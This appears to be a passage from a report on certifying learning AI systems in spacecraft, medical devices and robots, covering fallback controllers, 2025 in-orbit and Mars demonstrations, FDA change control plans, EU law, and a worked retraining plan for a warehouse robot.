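Safe mode works well during cruise, the long coast between planets, because the spacecraft is usually far from anything it could hit and its path changes little while it waits. Messages to and from Earth are slow, but engineers may have days to find the fault. An experimental network could fail during cruise without ending the mission, provided it could not damage anything before safe mode took over.

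During a landing, a spacecraft may not have time to wait for help from Earth. A descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes, which is usually less than the time needed to exchange messages with Earth. Time is short even on the Moon. If a lander is 500 metres above the lunar surface and descending at 20 metres per second when its computer enters safe mode and stops the engine, it will hit the ground about 15 seconds later at 45 metres per second. Radio signals would take up 2.6 of those seconds, leaving controllers less than 13 to understand the problem and respond.

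A lander needs a backup that can keep flying it if its neural network fails. ECSS gives the example of a network that estimates a lunar lander's distance from the surface to decide when to fire its engines. Firing too early wastes fuel, though the lander may still land, while firing too late causes a crash. One suggested design runs a conventional estimate alongside the network, compares the two, and checks whether the incoming data resemble the training data. The network may be more precise, but the conventional estimate is given more weight as the lander approaches the ground because it is more robust.

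If the conventional method is good enough to control the last and most dangerous part of the landing, the network is worth including only for what it adds earlier. The switch from the network to the conventional method also needs careful design, because a sudden change in estimated height near the ground could cause a crash.

Docking is an intermediate case between cruise and landing, because safe mode helps only if the spacecraft first moves onto a path that misses the target, as the backup did in the simulated docking trials described earlier. Otherwise, a spacecraft 10 metres from its target and closing at 0.2 metres per second will reach it in 50 seconds, even with every system off. In another ECSS example, a network measures the distance to the target from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model of motion with past measurements, calculates the range in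 which that distance should lie. If the network's measurement falls outside the range, the spacecraft can rely on other sensors or back away. This should catch sudden errors, but a slowly growing error could stay within the range, particularly if the filter uses the network's earlier measurements.

### Three demonstrations in 2025

German universities in Würzburg and Berlin developed InnoCube, a small satellite that launched in January 2025. Its LeLaR experiment tested a neural network that controls the satellite's attitude, the direction in which it points. The name *LeLaR* comes from the German for a learning attitude controller, but the learning took place on Earth. The researchers planned from the start to train the network with a simulated satellite, upload it and then test it in orbit (University of Würzburg, 2024). They first trained a basic version, then trained it further to produce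 the version that flew.

*LeLaR* (2025) reports the first successful demonstration in orbit of an AI-based controller for turning a satellite to a fixed direction and holding it there. The flight tested whether skills learned in simulation would work on the real satellite, and the paper also examines where the real and simulated satellites behaved differently. Attitude control was a sensible choice for a first test because a satellite that points the wrong way for a few minutes can often recover, and engineers can repeat the manoeuvre. The result is much weaker evidence for tasks where a first mistake cannot be undone.

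Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, researchers from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its usual motion controller with a network trained by reinforcement learning. They had trained the network in simulation, varying the robot's targets and mass distribution, and then tested it on the ground. The network successfully moved and turned the robot in weightlessness, but it did not learn during the flight. The experiment was also low-risk, because the robot moves slowly and the station's crew could retrieve it.

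In the third demonstration, the AI ran on Earth. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The models analysed images and terrain data from orbit and proposed waypoints, a job that people normally do. Before sending the commands, engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also made small changes, partly because ground-level pictures showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital data did. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

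For Perseverance, engineers had to approve two lists of waypoints, which people could read and a simulator could test, without deciding whether the AI was safe in general. Retraining or replacing the model would not have changed that procedure. The procedure works because a rover can stand still while people check its next drive, and because its existing navigation software still checks for obstacles during the drive. A network that fires thrusters several times a second leaves no time for such a review, so engineers have to approve the network itself.

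### Learning that has taken place in orbit

Some satellites have already trained models on board, though for less risky tasks. Experimenters trained simple models in orbit on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite launched in 2019, as part of work on protecting its camera from sunlight. In 2023, Růžička and colleagues described training a small image classifier aboard a satellite operated by the company D-Orbit. Training was fast because they kept a larger network frozen and trained only a small model on its output. Neither experiment used a learning network to control the spacecraft's movement.

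These cases fit the ECSS exception for simple models. An incorrect image label wastes some data, and engineers can discard the model afterwards. In AlphaGalileo's *World Premiere in Space*, LeLaR researcher Sergio Montenegro describes the InnoCube flight as the beginning of control systems that are "intelligent, adaptive and self-learning". The InnoCube controller did not learn in operation, so the flight did not test self-learning, the hardest part of that ambition.

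The rules for such systems are still at an early stage. A chart from ECSS (2025) lists a machine learning standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as new and either planned or in production. ESA has also funded a project to extend the handbook, with trials in detecting faults from satellite data, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. Machine learning developers train, test and adjust a model many times, which is difficult to fit into the sequence of formal reviews that space projects follow. ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* calls for a single life cycle that covers both, with separate quality measures for the data and the model. That would make it easier to approve a retrained network before each upload. A spacecraft that updates its own weights between contacts with Earth would still need to complete some of the approval checks on board.

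## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

A regulator can approve a change in advance if the maker can say what will change and what tests the result must pass. This is called a predetermined change, and it lets the maker release new versions without applying again each time. US law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022.

### What the maker must settle beforehand

The maker writes a plan, and the regulator assesses it together with the original machine:

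1. **Permitted changes.** "Improve the network" is too vague to assess. "Retrain the person detector's weights, with the same cameras, so that it misses fewer people" is specific enough to test.
2. **Data and acceptance tests.** The maker states where new training data will come from, who will hold the test cases and what scores a new version needs. It does this before it has any results, so it can't adjust the target later.
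3. **Monitoring and rollback.** The maker decides how to release a new version, what to measure afterwards and which results will make it restore the old one.
4. **Outer limits.** Any other change needs a new approval. So does a permitted change that the maker carries out or tests in a different way.

A certified parameter region comes with a proof, completed before learning begins, that covers every permitted version. A change plan usually proves nothing about an updated version in advance. It only specifies how the maker will test whether that version is acceptable. A change plan can therefore cover neural networks that process camera images, for which few useful proofs exist, but its evidence is only as good as its tests.

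### The medical-device precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: a list of modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The assessment must consider the modifications both individually and together, since changes that are harmless alone might be harmful in combination. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

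One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. But if the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new authorisation before offering this improvement, because the plan contains no test of predictions. In another example, the maker needs a new authorisation even though the change itself was planned, because it has to use a different method of deciding which answers are correct.

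To guard against gradual decline, the guidance has the maker compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one. If the maker compared each version only with the one before and allowed it to be one percentage point worse, performance could fall by ten points over ten updates. The maker must not put a version into use if it fails its tests for reasons connected with the plan. FDA can seize devices or seek a court order if a maker departs from its plan.

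These plans are in regular use. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

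Fibresolve is a frozen model that its maker retrained, so it is not a precedent for devices that learn in use. The 2024 guidance covers devices that update themselves automatically, and FDA says it "will consider" plans for them. FDA suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates, and a certified parameter region could serve as such a limit. But in the guidance's retraining examples, the manufacturer retrains and tests the model before release. Neither these examples nor the count of 28 plans shows that FDA has authorised a device that keeps learning in use.

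The precedent is also weaker for robots because 15 of the 28 plans were for radiology devices. A radiologist can often recheck an image that software has misread, but a robot may act on its mistake within a second.

### Article 43(4) and the gap for robots

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule that expressly covers learning in service. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn after sale, a change to it or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider predetermined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the law's requirements. The Article does not itself require hidden test data, staged release or rollback, so an assessor would have to decide how much of this to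 demand.

This rule does not cover most robots. The European Union's July 2026 amendments removed Article 43 from the provisions that would apply directly to machinery. The requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law include technical documentation and quality management, but not Article 43. Robot makers may therefore have to document planned changes without getting the exemption that this documentation supports under the AI Act.

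Under machinery law, planned changes are not substantial modifications, so a maker that assesses its own robot can plan for retraining as long as the robot still meets the safety requirements. If a notified body has issued a type-examination certificate, however, later modifications need additional approval, and the law does not expressly exempt planned changes from this.

The Commission probably can't add an exemption by itself, because its new power covers health and safety requirements, not approval procedures. A notified body might instead write a narrow range of versions into the original certificate, but it is uncertain whether the law permits this. A surgical robot is in a better position because it is a medical device, and medical devices remain in the part of the AI Act to which Article 43 applies.

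### Approving uses and places in stages

A change plan normally keeps the conditions of use fixed while the software changes. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose revising those conditions too. Their certificate would list permitted uses, each paired with a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. The list would grow or shrink as the maker and regulator learned more. They compare this with drug approval, in which regulators first allow a medicine for limited uses under close supervision.

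Testing would have three stages:

1. In early-phase testing, engineers model the system and look for problems in a laboratory, often before they have built anything.
2. In transitional testing, they operate it in real surroundings under close control and deliberately seek out difficult situations.
3. In confirmatory testing, people use it within the permitted pairs, and the maker reduces the monitoring as experience accumulates.

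An unexpected result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one. In Europe, the 2026 amendments let member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery under a national framework, which might provide a legal setting for the second stage.

Formal methods connect the stages. In Bakirtzis and colleagues' example, a delivery drone that loses its radio connection must land wherever it is, and might land on a delivery robot below. They model the town as a grid and leave two probabilities unspecified, p₁ for losing the connection and p₂ for regaining it. For each pair of values, a model checker finds the drone's best policy and calculates how likely the drone is to deliver its parcel without landing on a robot.

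If the designers assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone succeeds at least 93% of the time. If later tests show that they differ, the designers repeat the calculation with both values. They might then permit the drone only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might qualify, but a city might not unless someone adds radio masts or the drone can land safely on roofs.

The threshold gives engineers something to measure in place of the vague question of whether the drone is safe in a particular city. If p₁ applies to each move and the moves are independent, 19 moves without a lost connection are enough to show with 95% confidence that p₁ is below 0.15. The figures only illustrate the method, because a success rate of 93% would not satisfy an aviation authority.

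In this example the designers learn about the town, and a program calculates the drone's policy from the model. The drone does not learn in flight. To cover a component that does learn, such as a detector, engineers could make its error rate one of the open values. The certificate would then cover a retrained detector as long as its error rate stayed below the threshold, but someone would have to measure that rate for each version.

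### Letting the machine check its own certificate

Some of this checking can take place on the machine. In ENTRUST, a method developed by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, engineers write the argument of a safety case before deployment and leave gaps for evidence that depends on current conditions. The system fills these gaps while it runs. If a sensor slows down, for example, the software updates a probabilistic model of the system, calculates which configurations still meet the requirements and switches to one of them. The calculation provides the missing evidence. One of the test systems was a simulated underwater vehicle.

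Approving changes in advance suits a planner that chooses among configurations, because engineers have already modelled how each choice affects the result. New weights in a neural network are harder to handle, because the engineers' model can't predict their effect until someone has measured or bounded how the new network behaves.

Fisher and colleagues propose a form of "self-certification" in which the machine only checks its condition against its certified limits. They do not expect it to re-certify itself.

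Suppose a drone must report its flight status at least once a second, and its antenna is damaged. The drone's description of itself lists sending and receiving as functions of a working antenna. A monitor compares the damage with the safety requirements and warns the program that makes the drone's decisions. If only reception has failed, the drone can still send its reports and may be able to continue. If the antenna can no longer send and the drone has no other way to report, it may have to make an emergency landing. Engineers can use a model checker before deployment to examine what happens when any part fails at any time.

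The monitors have to come from the original safety case. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write them by hand at first, because safety cases are long, informal documents. If the safety case leaves out an assumption, no monitor will check it.

### A change plan for a warehouse robot

The warehouse robot from an earlier section has a laser scanner that can miss someone leaning into its path from above. Suppose the maker adds cameras and a neural network that stops the robot for such people. The network is frozen between uploads, and the fleet has 1,000 robots. A plan for retraining it might look like this, with invented numbers:

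| Part of the plan | Limit or test |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights for the camera network, with the same cameras and network structure |
| Fixed parts | Scanner, brakes, speed limit of 1.5 metres per second and update software |
| Conditions of use | Indoor warehouses with trained adult staff |
| Attempts | At most 12 a year, including failures |
| Acceptance | Detects the person in all 7,100 hidden test cases and does no worse than the first or latest version on people who crouch, kneel or lean |
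| Release | One week running without control of the robot, one week in control of 50 robots, then the whole fleet |
| Rollback | One confirmed missed person, or fewer than 2 or more than 17 camera stops in the week on 50 robots |

Suppose someone leans into a robot's path once in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the network misses at most one such person in 1,000, the robot fails dangerously at most about once in a million hours, the highest rate allowed for performance level d.

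By the failure-free formula, 4,600 test cases would show this miss rate with 99% confidence. That would be enough for one version, but with 12 attempts a year, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe version could reach 12%. To keep the yearly risk to 1%, the maker can allow each attempt a twelfth of it, which raises the number of cases for each attempt to about 7,100.

Even a network that misses only one person in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the test about half the time.

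An independent tester holds the test cases and tells the developers only whether a version passed. As long as every version passes, the developers learn nothing that would help them fit the network to the cases, so the tester can reuse the same set. If a version fails, the developers may adjust the network in response, so the tester has to draw a new set.

During the trial week, 50 robots drive for a total of 8,400 hours and should make about eight camera stops. More than 17 stops would suggest false alarms, or that people now get in the robots' way more often than the plan assumes. Fewer than two would suggest that the network is missing people. A count outside these limits triggers a rollback, which would happen by chance to about 0.5% of good versions. A version that tripled the number of stops would be detected about 94% of the time. One that missed nine people in ten would be detected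 only about 79% of the time, so staff also need to review a sample of recordings.

Restoring the old weights is not always enough. If the network starts missing people because the warehouse introduced new uniforms, the old version may miss them too. In that case, the plan should limit the robots to a very low speed until the maker has found the cause.

Retraining the network to recognise the new uniforms would be within the plan. The maker needs new approval to raise the speed to 2 metres per second, even if the new version recognises people from further away and does well in its tests. The maker also needs new approval if a warehouse opens to the public, even though the software has not changed.

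The plan would not work if each robot learned separately every night, which would mean 365,000 attempts a year. The required number of test cases would rise only to about 17,400, but a network ten times better than required would fail the test more than 80% of the time, and every failure would use up a set of hidden cases. Replacing the network every night would also leave no time for a two-week trial.

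### Can such plans be trusted?

A change plan can't set limits on hazards that nobody has foreseen. An ordinary certificate has the same weakness, because even a robot whose software never changes would encounter children if its warehouse opened to the public. A change plan adds the risk that retraining creates a hazard the tests don't cover. Monitoring may reveal that hazard, but perhaps only after an accident.

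Keeping the plan narrow is a better protection. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications and considers most changes to a device's approved uses too hard to judge in advance. The warehouse plan likewise leaves the scanner, brakes and speed limit unchanged.

Hidden test cases reduce over-fitting, but they become outdated. The maker has to add new ones, but could make the test easier if it chose them freely. The plan should therefore specify in advance how the tester will draw new cases, and from which sites. The FDA likewise asks makers how they will keep test data relevant and prevent developers from learning too much about data they use repeatedly.

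A robot's own assessment should not be the only check on its changes, because a fault in what it has learned could also affect that assessment. In the warehouse plan, the network neither runs nor scores its own tests. The maker could still have a conflict of interest. Under the FDA scheme, the maker tests each new version and documents the change in its own quality system. The agency expects a summary of earlier changes when the maker next applies for a new authorisation. An independent tester would give the regulator better evidence, though small companies might find it expensive.

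Regulators also need enough staff to assess the plans. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of AI devices authorised in the US grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025. Change plans mean the regulator does not have to review every update, but the first review is harder because it must cover versions that do not yet exist. The European Union has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

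*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance on assuring AI in operation is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. An aviation authority approving a change plan would have to decide for itself which measurements to require from aircraft in service. It could require the test results and rollback records of every release as a condition of approval, and use them to see how often approved plans let a bad version through.
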